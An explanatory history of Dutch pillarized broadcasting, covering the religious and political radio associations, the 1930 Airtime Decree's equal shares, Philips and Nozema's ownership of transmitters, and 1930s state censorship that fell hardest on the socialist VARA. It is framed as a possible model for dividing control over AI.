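# Dutch pillarized broadcasting: dividing airtime among social associations, and whether it is a model for dividing control over AI

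## What were the Dutch pillars, and why did each start its own broadcaster?

Under pillarized broadcasting, private associations in the Netherlands, each tied to a religious or political community, shared the country's radio stations and later its television channels. The system took shape in the 1920s, when most European countries were entrusting radio to the state or a single public broadcaster. The Dutch government instead let Catholic, Protestant, socialist and liberal associations make their own programmes, and in the Airtime Decree of 15 May 1930 it fixed how much time each would have. Rival groups shared a powerful new technology for a long time, even though at least one of them would have liked to run it alone, so the system may offer lessons about who should control artificial intelligence.

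The Dutch word for such a community is *zuil*, or pillar, as in separate columns under one national roof. The four pillars were Catholic, Protestant, socialist and, more loosely, liberal. "Pillarization" means the organisation of Dutch society along these lines from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s. Some historians question the term. Kennedy and Zwemer, in *Religion in the Modern Netherlands and the Problems of Pluralism*, discuss pillarization only "to the extent it is a useful concept at all". But it describes the daily life of some families fairly closely.

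### A Protestant family in Rotterdam

The critic and politician Aad Nuis described growing up in a pillar in his 2004 memoir, *Door alle zuilen heen, de onvermijdelijke polonaise*. His family was Reformed, which in the Netherlands means orthodox Calvinist. In September 1939 he started at a Reformed primary school, housed in a wooden hut; the Catholic and public-school children had their own huts a little further on. He later went to a Christian secondary school. The family went to church twice every Sunday, and there were boys', girls' and youth clubs around the church. His mother chaired the local Reformed women's association. His father, a train dispatcher, was no great joiner, but he paid dues to the Christian trade union and the Christian radio association, and voted without enthusiasm for the Anti-Revolutionary Party, the orthodox Calvinists' party. The family did not shop at the co-operative,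 which it considered too socialist. After the liberation in 1945 Nuis joined a non-religious scout troop in the neighbourhood, but soon moved, to his parents' relief, to a Reformed troop much further away.

A Catholic or socialist family could have listed similar organizations with different names. Canon van Nederland's *Radio and “pillarisation”*, an introduction for general readers, explains that each pillar had its own party, union, newspaper and, from the 1920s, radio service.

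Members of different pillars lived on the same streets in Rotterdam, but they were kept apart partly by what they had learned. Nuis's teachers told the class about the Sea Beggars, the rebels who captured Den Briel during the revolt against Spain, but left out the priests whom the same rebels hanged about three months later. Only children at the Catholic school next door heard about the priests. Conversation with Catholic neighbours was limited to polite greetings, the weather and the quality of the potatoes. A national broadcaster would have had to choose between such histories or avoid them.

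### How the leaders settled disputes

Nuis thought the pillars lived in peace because none of them could hope to win outright, so their leaders had to negotiate. He added that the Dutch of all pillars had far more in common than they realised. In his 1996 paper *The Dutch Audiovisual Landscape*, the legal scholar Egbert Dommering wrote that the leaders met regularly, settled ideological disputes among themselves and recorded the results as political compromises.

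The main precedent dates from 1917, when the parties settled their disputes over the right to vote and public money for religious schools in a single deal. According to Daalder's *The Netherlands* (1996), everyone accepted general suffrage, proportional representation, and full freedom and subsidies for religious schools. The Dutch call this the *Pacificatie*, or pacification.

To find out who these leaders were, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (1968), in *Verzuiling, pacificatie en kentering in de Nederlandse politiek*, looked for people who held more than one post on the boards of parties, unions, employers' organisations, broadcasting associations, newspapers and universities around 1962. He found many who held several posts within one pillar, but none with posts in different pillars, apart from a Catholic senator who taught at the public agricultural college because no Catholic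 one existed. Ordinary members sometimes strayed from their pillar (some churchgoing Catholics preferred the liberal party), but the leaders did not. They dealt with each other as spokesmen of separate blocs, which Lijphart thought was demanding because they constantly had to keep in mind the forces that might pull the country apart.

From the Dutch case and a few others Lijphart built a general theory of what he called consociational democracy, stable democracy in a divided society through power-sharing among group leaders. He took the term from the Latin *consociatio*, which the German theorist Johannes Althusius had used in 1603. Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, gave it four features:

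- Representatives of all the important rival groups govern together.
- Each group has as much autonomy as possible in its own affairs.
- Groups receive political representation and public appointments in proportion to their size. In a version that Daalder quotes, the same goes for public funds.
- Each minority has a veto, formal or informal, on the matters most vital to it.

The Netherlands fitted some parts of this list better than others. As Daalder pointed out, Dutch cabinets never included every major party, and the socialists had no cabinet seats at all until 1939. The civil service, the courts and the army also stayed fairly free of the pillars. The model fitted best in social and cultural life, including broadcasting, where each pillar ran its own institutions and the government divided subsidies proportionally. The division of broadcasting is therefore an example of group autonomy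 and proportional shares much more than of governing together.

Daalder's deeper objection was that the pillars were not yet fully formed in the 1910s, and that the bargain of 1917 helped create them as much as it resulted from them. Lijphart had presented the bargain as the leaders' answer to divisions that threatened to break the country up. Daalder argued that the pillars could grow safely because Dutch elites already had a habit of accommodation, going back to the Dutch Republic of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Lijphart, by contrast, concluded that power-sharing was simply the rational choice when civil strife threatened, because leaders in countries as different as Lebanon, Colombia and Malaysia had arrived at the same four features, mostly without knowing of one another. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, Lijphart (2002)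 later accepted that a tradition of accommodation helps, but denied that it is necessary. He also conceded that nobody had found a good way to measure how deeply divided a society is, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to copy the Dutch arrangement. If Lijphart is right, groups with enough to fear from one another can invent power-sharing from scratch. If Daalder is right, the written rules may be the easy part. His point about the order of events seems strong, at least for the Netherlands.

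### Five associations

Dutch radio began as a business. On 6 November 1919 the engineer Hanso Steringa Idzerda, who made radios and wanted to sell them, broadcast a concert programme from his home in The Hague. He had advertised it in a newspaper the day before. Lasting broadcasting began in Hilversum, a small town near Amsterdam, where the Nederlandsche Seintoestellen Fabriek (NSF), a manufacturer of transmitting equipment, put a trial transmitter on the air on 21 July 1923. A committee called the Hilversumsche Draadlooze Omroep (HDO, "Hilversum wireless broadcasting") made the programmes. The media scholar Joan Hemels noted in *Der katholische Rundfunk im niederländischen Rundfunksystem von 1925 bis 1975* that the broadcasts created demand for the receivers the factory went on to mass-produce.

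The pillars entered broadcasting by renting evenings on the NSF's transmitter, and orthodox Protestants were the first to do so. Their Nederlandsche Christelijke Radio Vereeniging (NCRV), which started in 1924, paid 3,000 guilders a year for one evening a week, according to *Religious denominations in a cabinet*, the Nieuwe Instituut museum's account of radio in a Rotterdam house. The NCRV's purpose, as Dommering quotes it, was to "put the beautiful invention of radio at the service of the Lord".

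Catholics followed with the Katholieke Radio Omroep (KRO) in 1925. The dates in Hemels make it doubtful that this was a response to the socialists' association, as Dommering calls it. In September 1924, more than a year before the socialists organised, several people warned a Catholic society for the defence of the faith that other churches were using radio. The society appointed a committee in January 1925, and the bishops encouraged it. The Dominican priest L. H. Perquin, a former censor of a Catholic newspaper, drove the effort. He saw radio as a powerful way to make the Catholic view of life known. He also wanted Catholic programmes to counteract the "neutral" outlook and the ideas of other groups, which he thought might confuse Catholic listeners. The first transmission, on 4 October 1925, was a high mass from Perquin's parish church, and the HDO's staff did the technical work.

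The Vereeniging van Arbeiders Radio Amateurs (VARA), the "association of workers' radio amateurs", brought together socialist hobbyists in November 1925 and took the Saturday evening airtime. Its purpose was openly political. *Het Nederlandse omroepwezen in hoofdtrekken geschetst*, a sketch of Dutch broadcasting from the 1970s, describes VARA as serving the labour movement's struggle. In 1927, VARA formally tied itself to the socialist party.

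The liberal Protestant broadcaster, the Vrijzinnig Protestantsche Radio Omroep (VPRO), founded in 1926, asked only for an occasional religious programme. It objected on principle to dividing radio among the pillars and would have preferred one national broadcaster that encouraged tolerance.

The remaining broadcaster, the HDO, changed its name, merged with a competitor and became the Algemeene Vereeniging Radio Omroep (AVRO), the "general" broadcasting association, on 1 January 1928. *AVRO komt tot stand na fusie ANRO en NOV*, a short chronicle of the merger, quotes AVRO's aim of promoting broadcasting without preference for any religious or political tendency, and keeping out whatever might hurt people who thought differently.

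The associations did not all want the same thing from radio. *A Short History of the Dutch Broadcasting Policy* (2005) describes groups that hoped both to reach their own people and to persuade everyone else. Perquin's reasons include a third aim, keeping out other people's persuasion, which a share in somebody else's station would have done little to achieve.

### Why there was no national broadcaster

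The NSF in Hilversum lent the HDO its transmitter free of charge, and both assumed that the government would eventually build a single national broadcaster around the HDO. Willem Vogt, who led the HDO, had in mind one company that would represent all classes and denominations. Several attempts to create a broadcaster like this failed between 1925 and 1929.

One reason is that AVRO, the proposed national broadcaster, was also a competitor. It considered the other associations superfluous and had bad relations with the KRO, the NCRV and VARA; with VARA it was close to open war. Hemels's membership figures for 1930 show how far AVRO could claim to represent the country. AVRO had 180,000 members, the KRO 80,000, the NCRV and VARA 70,000 each and the VPRO 9,000. AVRO was the largest, with about 44 per cent of the total, but the KRO, the NCRV and VARA together had 40,000 more members.

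Disagreement over neutrality was another reason. AVRO promised to leave out what might offend, but this did not satisfy people like Perquin, who regarded the neutral outlook as one of the rival views from which Catholics needed protection. Even the VPRO, which agreed with AVRO that radio should be national, refused to recognise AVRO as the body to run it and offered its own association for religious broadcasts instead.

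The religious associations could also refuse to join a national scheme. In 1927 the KRO and the NCRV built their own transmitter at Huizen, near Hilversum, so controlling the NSF's station was no longer enough to bring them in. The government did not impose a national scheme.

AVRO became another pillar broadcaster, more or less against its will. It was neutral in name but mostly liberal in outlook. Lijphart found that liberals as a group also formed a separate pillar mainly because the other three pillars left them no choice, and that AVRO kept insisting on the word "general".

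### External and internal pluralism

Media scholars distinguish two ways of getting a variety of views on the air. Under internal pluralism, one broadcaster must represent all of them in its own programmes. The usual example is the BBC, which aims to serve the whole of British society. Under external pluralism, different groups have their own outlets, each free to be partisan, and the variety comes from all the outlets together.

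Dommering gave three arguments for the external kind. First, the associations appoint their own managers, so whoever holds the majority in parliament does not control the broadcasters. Second, a single organisation that has to reflect every current in society imposes objectivity on itself, whereas an association can say plainly what it thinks, because another will say the opposite on another channel or at another hour. Dommering thought this often worked better. Third, the associations had to compete. Early radio had room for very few stations, and listeners in a country with one broadcaster took what it offered, while Dutch associations had to win paying members from the start, which he believed helped the quality of the programmes.

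He wrote that external pluralism suits political opinion, but suits culture and education less well and entertainment not at all, since there is little point in several organisations each producing light programmes for the same general public. It also depends on listeners identifying with an association, and he thought the system's fatal flaw was that they stopped doing so.

The argument about clarity also has a gap, because one association's bias balances another's only for people who listen to both. The associations aimed their programmes mainly at their own pillars, and a Catholic who used the KRO as Perquin intended would not have heard VARA's reply.

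The argument about power is the strongest of the three, but it covers less than it seems to. In Lijphart's survey of board seats around 1962, the Catholic and Protestant broadcasters shared leading figures with the other organisations of their pillars, and most of the links he found involved party executives or parliamentary groups. A parliamentary majority could not appoint the KRO's managers, but Catholic politicians might well serve alongside them. The Dutch had split control of radio among several sets of leaders who already held power elsewhere. Listeners did not necessarily gain much say over those leaders. At the bishops' request, the KRO settled its legal form in talks with the large Catholic organisations in 1926. It became a foundation, so the people who paid for it had no legally defined rights as members.

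## How was radio time divided after 1930, and who owned the transmitters?

Until 1930 an association's airtime depended on what it could rent or swap. On 2 July 1929, the day before a general election, VARA took over all of AVRO's hours in return for 1,000 guilders and VARA's own hours on Queen Wilhelmina's birthday. That September a small society of freethinkers made its first broadcast in time rented from AVRO through VARA. *De preutschheidszedemeesters* (De Kock, 2018), a history of how the Dutch parliament responded to new media between the wars, describes both deals.

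In 1930 the government replaced these arrangements with fixed shares of airtime. The associations still made the programmes, and the transmitters remained privately owned for another five years. A comparison with AI has to treat the division of airtime and the ownership of transmitters separately.

### Who could get a licence

The state had legal control of the airwaves before broadcasting began. A law of 1852 gave it the sole right to lay telegraph lines or authorise others to do so. When parliament extended the law to telephones in 1904, it used broad wording to cover later inventions too, and included apparatus with no wires between the end points. According to de Kock, this in effect made it illegal to listen to the radio until parliament changed the law in 1914. The NSF in Hilversum transmitted under a manufacturer's licence from the PTT, the state post, telegraph and telephone company.

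In November 1927 parliament agreed to keep the existing division of airtime for the time being. AVRO's predecessor had the Hilversum station and had to give up a little time to VARA and the VPRO. The KRO and the NCRV had Huizen, where they had to admit the VPRO once a week. *Zendtijdverdeling radio gehandhaafd*, a short chronicle entry, lists two proposals that the minister of public works, Hendrik van der Vegte, turned down. A state committee under the Catholic politician Ruys de Beerenbrouck had proposed a single general broadcaster, in which the associations would hold shares in proportion to their following in the population. The other proposal was an annual levy of ten guilders on every radio owner.

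Parliament amended the 1904 act in February 1928 but left the question of who would broadcast to a government order. The historian Willem Melching reconstructed the dispute partly from the archives of the electrical company Philips. In *De omroepkwestie*, he explains that Van Dijk of the Anti-Revolutionary Party secured an important amendment requiring the minister to divide airtime "fairly" (*naar billijkheid*). Melching thinks everyone knew by then what this meant, because the KRO and the NCRV already had their station. But the amendment did not define fairness, so on paper the minister had a lot of discretion.

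Before the 1929 election, VARA wanted extra time for socialist candidates, while AVRO wanted a ban on all party broadcasts during the campaign. A new body, the Radio Council, instead opened up hours when the stations had been silent and assigned each quarter of an hour by lot. De Kock points out that this gave small parties that normally had no airtime a chance to broadcast. The council also refused a government request to favour the coalition parties.

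The radio regulations of 1930 then set the conditions for a licence. In September 1926, Van der Vegte had already indicated what the government was looking for when he licensed the KRO and the NCRV to use a second wavelength. He argued that they had grown out of different groups in the population, had been founded specifically to broadcast, and sought no financial gain. The minister could also withdraw a licence, as happened to the freethinkers in 1936.

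### The shares

Van der Vegte's successor, the Catholic politician Paul Reymer, published the Airtime Decree on 15 May 1930. Melching and *Reymer publiceert fel omstreden Zendtijdbesluit*, a chronicle entry on the decree, give the same figures:

- AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA received 20 per cent of airtime each.
- A general programme, which the associations were to make together, received 15 per cent.
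- The VPRO and a number of very small bodies received the remaining 5 per cent.

The AVRO and the VARA shared the Hilversum station, and the KRO and the NCRV stayed at Huizen. The VPRO had most of the remaining 5 per cent of airtime, including Friday evenings at Hilversum. The rest of that share went to groups such as the freethinkers, a police broadcaster, an adult education service and, according to offshoreradio.info's *‘Godsdienstlasteraars’ uit de ether geweerd*, an education fund for shipping.

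Hemels gives each of the four large associations a quarter of the time left after 5 per cent went to the VPRO and the small bodies, or 23.75 per cent. This is 3.75 percentage points more than the 20 per cent figure. The difference equals a quarter of the 15 per cent for the general programme, so Hemels probably counted that programme as belonging equally to the four associations.

The form of the general programme is less clear. According to the chronicle entry, it filled every Monday at Hilversum and every Friday at Huizen. Melching describes joint broadcasts on special occasions and says they hardly worked in practice. One day in seven is 14.3 per cent, so the weekly version fits the decree better, at least as a plan.

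According to Melching, the division into four equal shares stayed the same from 1930 until the 1960s, however many people listened to each association. The Broadcasting Act of 1967 introduced the rule that membership determined airtime. De Kock and Dommering therefore seem to be mistaken about the earlier period. De Kock writes that airtime depended on representation in parliament, and Dommering, who also mentions the equal shares, writes that it depended on the number of subscribing members. Neither rule would have produced four equal shares.

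### Equal shares and unequal memberships

Hemels's membership figures make it possible to work out what Reymer's choice meant. The table leaves out the much smaller VPRO.

| Association | Members in 1930 | Share of the four's members, 1930 | Share of the four's separate airtime | Share of the four's members, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 180,000 | 45% | 25% | 33% |
| KRO | 80,000 | 20% | 25% | 27% |
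| NCRV | 70,000 | 17.5% | 25% | 21% |
| VARA | 70,000 | 17.5% | 25% | 18% |

The decree gave AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA 20 per cent of all airtime each. If Reymer had divided that 80 per cent by membership, AVRO would have had 36 per cent of all airtime, the KRO 16, and the NCRV and VARA 14 each. AVRO therefore had about two and a half times as many members per hour of airtime as the NCRV or VARA.

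Airtime had matched membership more closely before the decree. According to the chronicle entry, the decree halved AVRO's time. If its new share of 20 per cent was half the old one, AVRO had previously filled about 40 per cent of all airtime, close to its 45 per cent share of the members.

Reymer's decree gave the four associations equal airtime, which fits awkwardly with Lijphart's account of power-sharing, in which groups receive shares in proportion to their size. He did so perhaps partly because one station was already divided equally. The KRO and the NCRV had planned Huizen with each controlling half the time, and Reymer extended the same split to AVRO and VARA at Hilversum.

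Paid-up membership may also not have been the right measure. The Ruys de Beerenbrouck committee had wanted to use each association's following in the population. Perquin would certainly have wanted to broadcast to Catholics who paid nothing to the KRO, as well as to its members.

Politics probably mattered more than either of these. The religious parties had a majority in parliament, and Melching attributes the equal shares to a hard political fight that they won. VARA had long been willing to accept a few hours on a national broadcaster, but it got 20 per cent of the airtime by following the KRO and the NCRV and behaving like a pillar.

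By 1939 the associations' shares of total membership were closer to their shares of airtime. The KRO's membership had doubled to 161,000, while AVRO had gained only 17,000 members. Equal airtime may have helped the smaller associations recruit, but the pillars were also still growing as organisations, and the membership figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

Equal treatment also applied only to the associations already on the air. Melching notes that for decades new organisations could not become licensed broadcasters. A rule based on membership would have been better for AVRO and might also have let newcomers in.

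### AVRO's protest

AVRO had begun campaigning before the decree. On 18 May 1929 it gave Van der Vegte a petition with 400,000 signatures. Hans Knot reprinted the text in *Demonstreren voor je eigen radiostation* on offshoreradio.info. The signatories called AVRO's airtime its "historically acquired possession" and asked the minister to reject other groups' attempts to take it. They also wanted AVRO to have a full week on its own station, on the best wavelength. The country had only two stations, so this would have given AVRO half of all airtime.

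When Reymer did the opposite, AVRO held protest meetings around the country, evening after evening. So many people queued for the meeting at the Concertgebouw in Amsterdam that AVRO hired a theatre as well. AVRO raised money with the slogan "Airtime halved, contribution doubled". An action committee called De Vrije Luistervinken told Queen Wilhelmina that there was bitterness among her people because the government had expropriated half of AVRO's time to benefit party politics that splintered the nation.

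*Dutch Radio Upheaval*, a report in the New Zealand magazine *Radio Record* from November 1930, says a petition to the Queen drew 460,000 signatures, all from people over 18. A leaflet then called for 50,000 listeners to come to The Hague. On 6 September about 140,000 came, more than the police could manage. Knot, relying on Dutch newspapers, puts the crowd at 150,000. It was the largest demonstration in the country's history up to that time.

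These numbers are hard to interpret. The 460,000 signatures outnumber the members of all five associations together, about 409,000. But signing was easy, and AVRO's 1929 petition was open to anyone in a household with a radio. Someone who signed to keep AVRO's concerts may have had no objection to the KRO. Still, many people evidently did not want the government to divide radio time by pillar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Dutch lived contentedly in closed communities.

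The KRO, the NCRV and VARA were all satisfied with the decree. VARA, the socialist association, had gained from it, since its extra hours at Hilversum came out of AVRO's. *Radio Record* nevertheless explained the protest as a quarrel between favoured religious associations and the other two, AVRO and the socialists.

A more considered criticism, *De verdeeling van den radiozendtijd in Nederland*, appeared in *Neerlandia*, the journal of a cultural league that had been asking for a national broadcaster since the 1920s. The league proposed giving one station entirely to good music, general education and entertainment that anyone could enjoy without taking offence. The associations with a religious or political message would share the other station. The league thought this would satisfy the legal duty of fairness because the public would consider it fair, even if the associations disagreed.

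The proposal was based on fairness to listeners, whereas Reymer had been fair to associations. It has some force, since many people in every pillar mostly wanted music. But it would not have persuaded anyone who shared Perquin's distrust of neutral programmes. Reymer's general programme was a much smaller version of the same idea. It offended AVRO too, because it let the pillar associations help make "general" radio.

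The protest failed. As long as the Netherlands had only two wavelengths, AVRO could recover its hours only by taking them from another association. By the time of the demonstration, its leaders had softened their demands and were also suggesting extra transmitters, which were not yet possible, according to Knot's article on offshoreradio.info.

AVRO's supporters feared for their programmes as well as for national unity. *Radio Record* reported that religious lectures and services had replaced popular concerts and classical music. Figures for 1937 in Terra Media's *Radio Netherlands* suggest that this was exaggerated or did not last. Light music took up 57 per cent of AVRO's time, 52 per cent of the KRO's and 65 per cent of VARA's, which supports Dommering's complaint that the system duplicated entertainment. Only the NCRV was very different, with 27 per cent light music, 32 per cent serious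 music and 41 per cent talk.

### Money and studios

Before the war, the associations lived on contributions from members and supporters and on sales of their programme guides, according to Hemels. Listeners paid no licence fee until the German occupation. In the same summer that the Airtime Decree divided Dutch radio hours among several associations, Belgian politicians divided the board seats of a single new national broadcasting institute. Flemings, Walloons and people from Brussels each got a third of the seats, and each third was divided among Catholics, liberals and socialists. The institute drew 90 per cent of its income from licence fees, according to *Nationale omroep België*.

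Each association published its own programme guide, which brought in income and, Dommering writes, was meant to create a bond between the association and its members. Every guide listed all the associations' programmes, so a household needed only one. AVRO's guide had a circulation of 230,000 in 1930, well above the association's membership in Hemels's table.

This funding protected the associations from the government, since no minister could threaten to cut a subsidy. It also weakened the parity set by the decree, because AVRO had the same number of hours as the NCRV but far more paying members. If members of both paid roughly the same, AVRO could spend more than twice as much on each hour.

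The associations had separate studios too. AVRO's predecessor started in a room at the NSF factory, while the KRO worked first in Amsterdam and later in Hilversum. For a long time the associations did little together. A joint committee set up in 1927 did not include AVRO, the largest association, which joined the others only in 1936, when a central bureau replaced the committee.

### Philips and the Huizen station

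The KRO and the NCRV called the Huizen transmitter their own, but Philips paid for most of it. Philips was also the parent company of the NSF, which owned the Hilversum transmitter. Melching describes how this came about.

To sell radio sets, Philips needed attractive programmes. In April 1926 Anton Philips wrote confidentially to the NSF's director, A. Dubois, that the country needed a second transmitter so that the HDO, AVRO's predecessor, could broadcast separately from the "sectarians". He told Dubois to adjust his cost estimates, if necessary, to make the plan look feasible.

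Then, on 11 September, Van der Vegte gave the licence for the second wavelength to the KRO and the NCRV, which had no transmitter. The HDO had plenty of airtime but too little support in the state radio committee to become the national broadcaster. In October Dubois attended the NCRV's general meeting and reported to Philips that the association's membership was growing fast and included four sitting cabinet ministers.

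Philips changed sides within weeks. It did not like the religious associations, but it wanted legislation quickly and decided they were more likely to deliver it. In December 1926 Philips, the KRO and the NCRV secretly agreed to set up a company, half for Philips and half for the two associations. The associations put in hardly any cash, because the licence counted as their contribution. Philips supplied a complete transmitter as a loan. The project cost about 100,000 guilders, and the station opened on 22 October 1927. The associations received a 50 per cent discount and, as far as Melching could discover, paid back only a limited part of what they owed.

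One industrial group backed both stations while four associations argued over hours. Melching reports no attempt by Philips to influence what the associations broadcast, and the company seems to have been interested in selling receivers. But its choice of partner strongly influenced who would have a secure place on the air.

The licence mattered more than the equipment. The KRO and the NCRV had an agreement for a transmitter three months after getting a licence. The HDO had been close to the NSF from the start, but it lost because the minister had licensed somebody else.

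### Nozema

The state extended its role to the transmitters in 1935, when a law of 22 July gave a new company, Nozema, the exclusive task of building and running them. Government and parliament wanted to stop each association from acquiring its own transmitter, at a cost that would partly end up "in the hands of industry", according to the National Archives' guide to the company's papers, *Inventaris van het archief van de NV Gemengd Bedrijf Nederlandsche Omroep-Zendermaatschappij (NOZEMA)* (Bervoets, 2010).

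The law fixed who owned the transmitters. According to *Intrekking van de Radio-Omroep-Zender-Wet 1935* (2000), a government memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the state held 60 per cent through the PTT, and AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA together held 40 per cent. Hemels puts each association's share at 10 per cent. The VPRO had airtime but no shares.

The state's shareholding alone would have given it control of the transmitters, but most of the board's members were delegates from the broadcasters. According to Bervoets, the board appointed the director, advised the government on broadcasting and had wide powers over technical matters and even the division of airtime. The minister set each broadcaster's share of airtime, so the board presumably worked out the details within those limits. The first director was Dubois, who had run the NSF.

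The state therefore had a majority of the shares, while the associations had a majority on the board. This gave the associations considerable practical control over equipment owned mostly by the state. A board majority protected them less than a majority of the shares would have, because the balance on a board can change while the ownership stays the same. By 2000, according to the Tweede Kamer memorandum, ministers appointed six of the eleven board members.

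A company with the only transmitters could in principle refuse to carry a broadcaster it disliked. But the law, at least in its later form, required Nozema to transmit the programmes that licensed public broadcasters offered it.

Nozema took over the equipment at Hilversum and Huizen and began a new transmitter site at Lopik and Jaarsveld. It also helped distribute radio by wire. Subscribers to a local radio exchange received programmes by cable and needed only a loudspeaker and a selector switch, not an expensive receiver. The sound was often better, but the number of stations was limited. Municipalities and private firms ran many of the exchanges. Nozema coordinated them and operated a few itself, including one in Delft.

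The International Broadcasting Union arranged which channels each country could use, and Nozema's board sent representatives to it. The number of hours a Dutch minister could divide depended on those negotiations.

The table sets out who controlled each layer in the 1930s.

| Layer | Before Nozema | From Nozema's creation to 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths | International agreement | International agreement, with Nozema's board taking part |
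| Licences and airtime shares | The responsible minister | The responsible minister |
| Programmes | Each association, subject to state censorship from 1930 | Each association, subject to state censorship |
| Income | Members, supporters and buyers of programme guides | The same |
| Studios | The separate associations | The separate associations |
| Hilversum transmitter | The NSF, a subsidiary of Philips | Nozema |
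| Huizen transmitter | A company owned half by Philips, half by the KRO and the NCRV | Nozema |
| Shares in Nozema | – | PTT 60 per cent; AVRO, KRO, NCRV and VARA 10 per cent each |
| Nozema's board | – | Mostly delegates of the broadcasters |
| Distribution by wire | Municipal and commercial exchanges | Municipal and commercial exchanges, with Nozema coordinating and running some |

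## Who decided what could be said on the air in the 1930s?

Several groups made Dutch radio programmes in the 1930s, and no company, party or association controlled both stations. From August 1930, however, every association had to submit its programmes before broadcast to the Radio Control Commission, a state body that could stop any programme.

### Why censorship seemed acceptable

The politicians who wanted separate religious broadcasters generally also wanted strong censorship. Melching quotes the Catholic leader Ruys de Beerenbrouck, who warned that radio enters the family circle and can do great harm before anyone can prevent it. Catholics and Protestants had suitable programmes from their own associations, but they could still hear the others. Socialist broadcasts were harder to keep out of a home than a socialist newspaper, because a receiver that picked up the Catholic KRO could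 usually pick up the socialist VARA too.

The minister of public works announced the plan on 29 January 1929, when he installed the Radio Council. It faced an obvious legal objection, because the Dutch constitution let anyone publish thoughts or feelings through the printing press without prior permission. In an article held by DBNL, the digital library of Dutch literature, a critic argued that the same protection should cover film and radio.

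According to Sugiura's *オランダにおけるラジオの普及と放送の検閲* (2007), a Japanese study of Dutch radio and its censorship, the government maintained that radio was not print. The broadcasters answered that the article predated radio and should be applied according to its spirit. The government's narrow reading prevailed because radio reached a mass audience at once and a speaker's tone of voice could stir listeners in ways that print could not. Most scholars and lawyers also thought some control was necessary, and many sociologists of the time thought the masses would believe whatever they heard.

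In October 1930 the lower house rejected a motion by the socialist leader Albarda to abolish radio censorship, according to IISG's *Donker Nederland*, a catalogue note on a booklet by the VARA commentator Meyer Sluyser. Sluyser called the censorship meddlesome supervision of adults and blamed the motion's defeat on fear of the labour movement.

The liberals did much less. The historian Huub Wijfjes, whose book *Radio onder restrictie* (1988) is the main study of the subject, thought they hardly resisted because they resented the division of airtime and, above all, VARA's behaviour. A reviewer of the book at DBNL wanted to know more about this, since liberals rejected censorship in principle. If Wijfjes is right, the division of airtime had weakened the opposition to censorship by giving liberals a grievance against VARA, the association the censors would interfere with most.

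### How the Commission worked

The Commission started on 16 July 1930 with five members nominated by several ministries. Associations sent in their programmes with a description of the contents. If the Commission had doubts, it asked for more detail, and it could then approve the programme, demand changes or refuse it. When the members could not agree, the minister decided.

A censor who heard something plainly unacceptable during a broadcast could also switch off the transmission without asking anyone. Listeners sometimes suddenly heard classical music instead, and Sugiura reports public complaints that the government was interfering arbitrarily. An association that broadcast without permission or departed from the approved text could lose airtime, though for a minor lapse in wording it got a stern warning.

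The original grounds for a ban were the security of the state, public order and good morals, according to DBNL's *Vrijheid links aangetast*, a chronicle entry from 1933. In practice they covered a great deal. Sugiura lists some of the things the Commission refused:

- attacks on a party, a company or another organisation
- praise of one particular party or denomination
- advertisements for books, so that large publishers could not buy their way to higher sales
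- slang and other words on a list of forbidden terms
- favourable or frank talk about sex, with even serious discussions of marriage confined to late at night

The first two rules weaken the case for having separate associations. Dommering valued each association's freedom to speak plainly, but in the 1930s the associations often needed the Commission's permission to do so.

### How much it banned, and whose programmes

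In the best-known figures, from *Liberal or Radical?*, the media scholar Tabe Bergman reports that the Commission completely or partly banned more than a thousand programmes before the war, almost 700 of them VARA's. Sugiura, working from Wijfjes's tables, puts VARA's share of all refusals at 73 per cent over ten years, and at more than 80 per cent between 1933 and 1935.

A thousand programmes banned in whole or in part over just under ten years is about two a week for the whole system, and most of the bans were partial, so most programmes passed. But VARA, with only about a fifth of the airtime, had roughly ten times as many refusals per hour on the air as all the other broadcasters together.

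Part of the difference must come from what VARA tried to broadcast, since an association that stuck to light music would have had little trouble under any censor. During the Depression, VARA made many programmes calling on workers to unite, at a time when the government feared strikes and demonstrations and pressed the Commission to be strict. The KRO came a distant second, mostly because it kept advertising Catholic organisations.

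Sugiura reports that public order was the reason for 43 per cent of the Commission's interventions between 1930 and 1940, more than state security or morals. The total rose sharply in 1933, and interventions for state security rose again in 1939, when the government was trying to stay out of the war. Foreign dictators were a delicate subject from the beginning. Hahn (1930), in *Olie op het vuur*, is a cartoon about a VARA broadcast that broke off on 13 September of that year. Its archive entry also lists a 1931 drawing about a banned VARA item on Mussolini's alleged order to murder the Italian socialist Giacomo Matteotti.

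These counts probably understate the Commission's influence, because they leave out everything programme-makers decided not to submit. According to the review at DBNL, programme-makers had to take account of the censor even in light entertainment, such as AVRO's variety show *Bonte Dinsdagavondtrein* and VARA's comic character Ome Keesje.

### The 1933 rules and VARA's day off the air

In February 1933 sailors mutinied on De Zeven Provinciën, a Dutch warship in the East Indies, and the government ended the mutiny by bombing the ship. It then took a series of measures against the left, including a royal decree, in force from 22 April, that tightened radio censorship. Programmes could no longer contain any "direct, indirect or covert" undermining of religion, morality, authority or national vigour. They also could not be aimed at listeners in a friendly country that had forbidden them. Political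 statements could only set out or explain political principles.

The last of these rules probably hurt VARA most. An association could still explain socialism, but could hardly say what socialists thought of the government's latest wage cut. Hendrik Colijn, the prime minister, threatened to take away all of VARA's airtime. The government also banned socialist songs, including the "Internationale".

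The sharpest clash followed in January 1934, when Germany executed Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutchman convicted in Leipzig of setting fire to the Reichstag. VARA reported the execution and then fell silent for five minutes. As punishment, it had to stay off the air for all of 27 January. The minister of the interior, J. A. de Wilde, offered the free hours to AVRO and the NCRV, but both refused them "for sporting reasons", according to DBNL's *De VARA wordt bestraft met uitzendverbod*. De Wilde told the upper house that if this happened again, the Netherlands would have no choice but to let the state do the broadcasting.

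This is perhaps the best evidence from the 1930s that dividing airtime restrained the government. The NCRV turned De Wilde down even though many of its members belonged to his party, the Anti-Revolutionary Party. AVRO also refused to profit from VARA's punishment, though it had been VARA's bitterest competitor and had lost half its own hours in 1930. Perhaps the leaders of both associations saw that a minister who could reassign VARA's hours might later reassign theirs.

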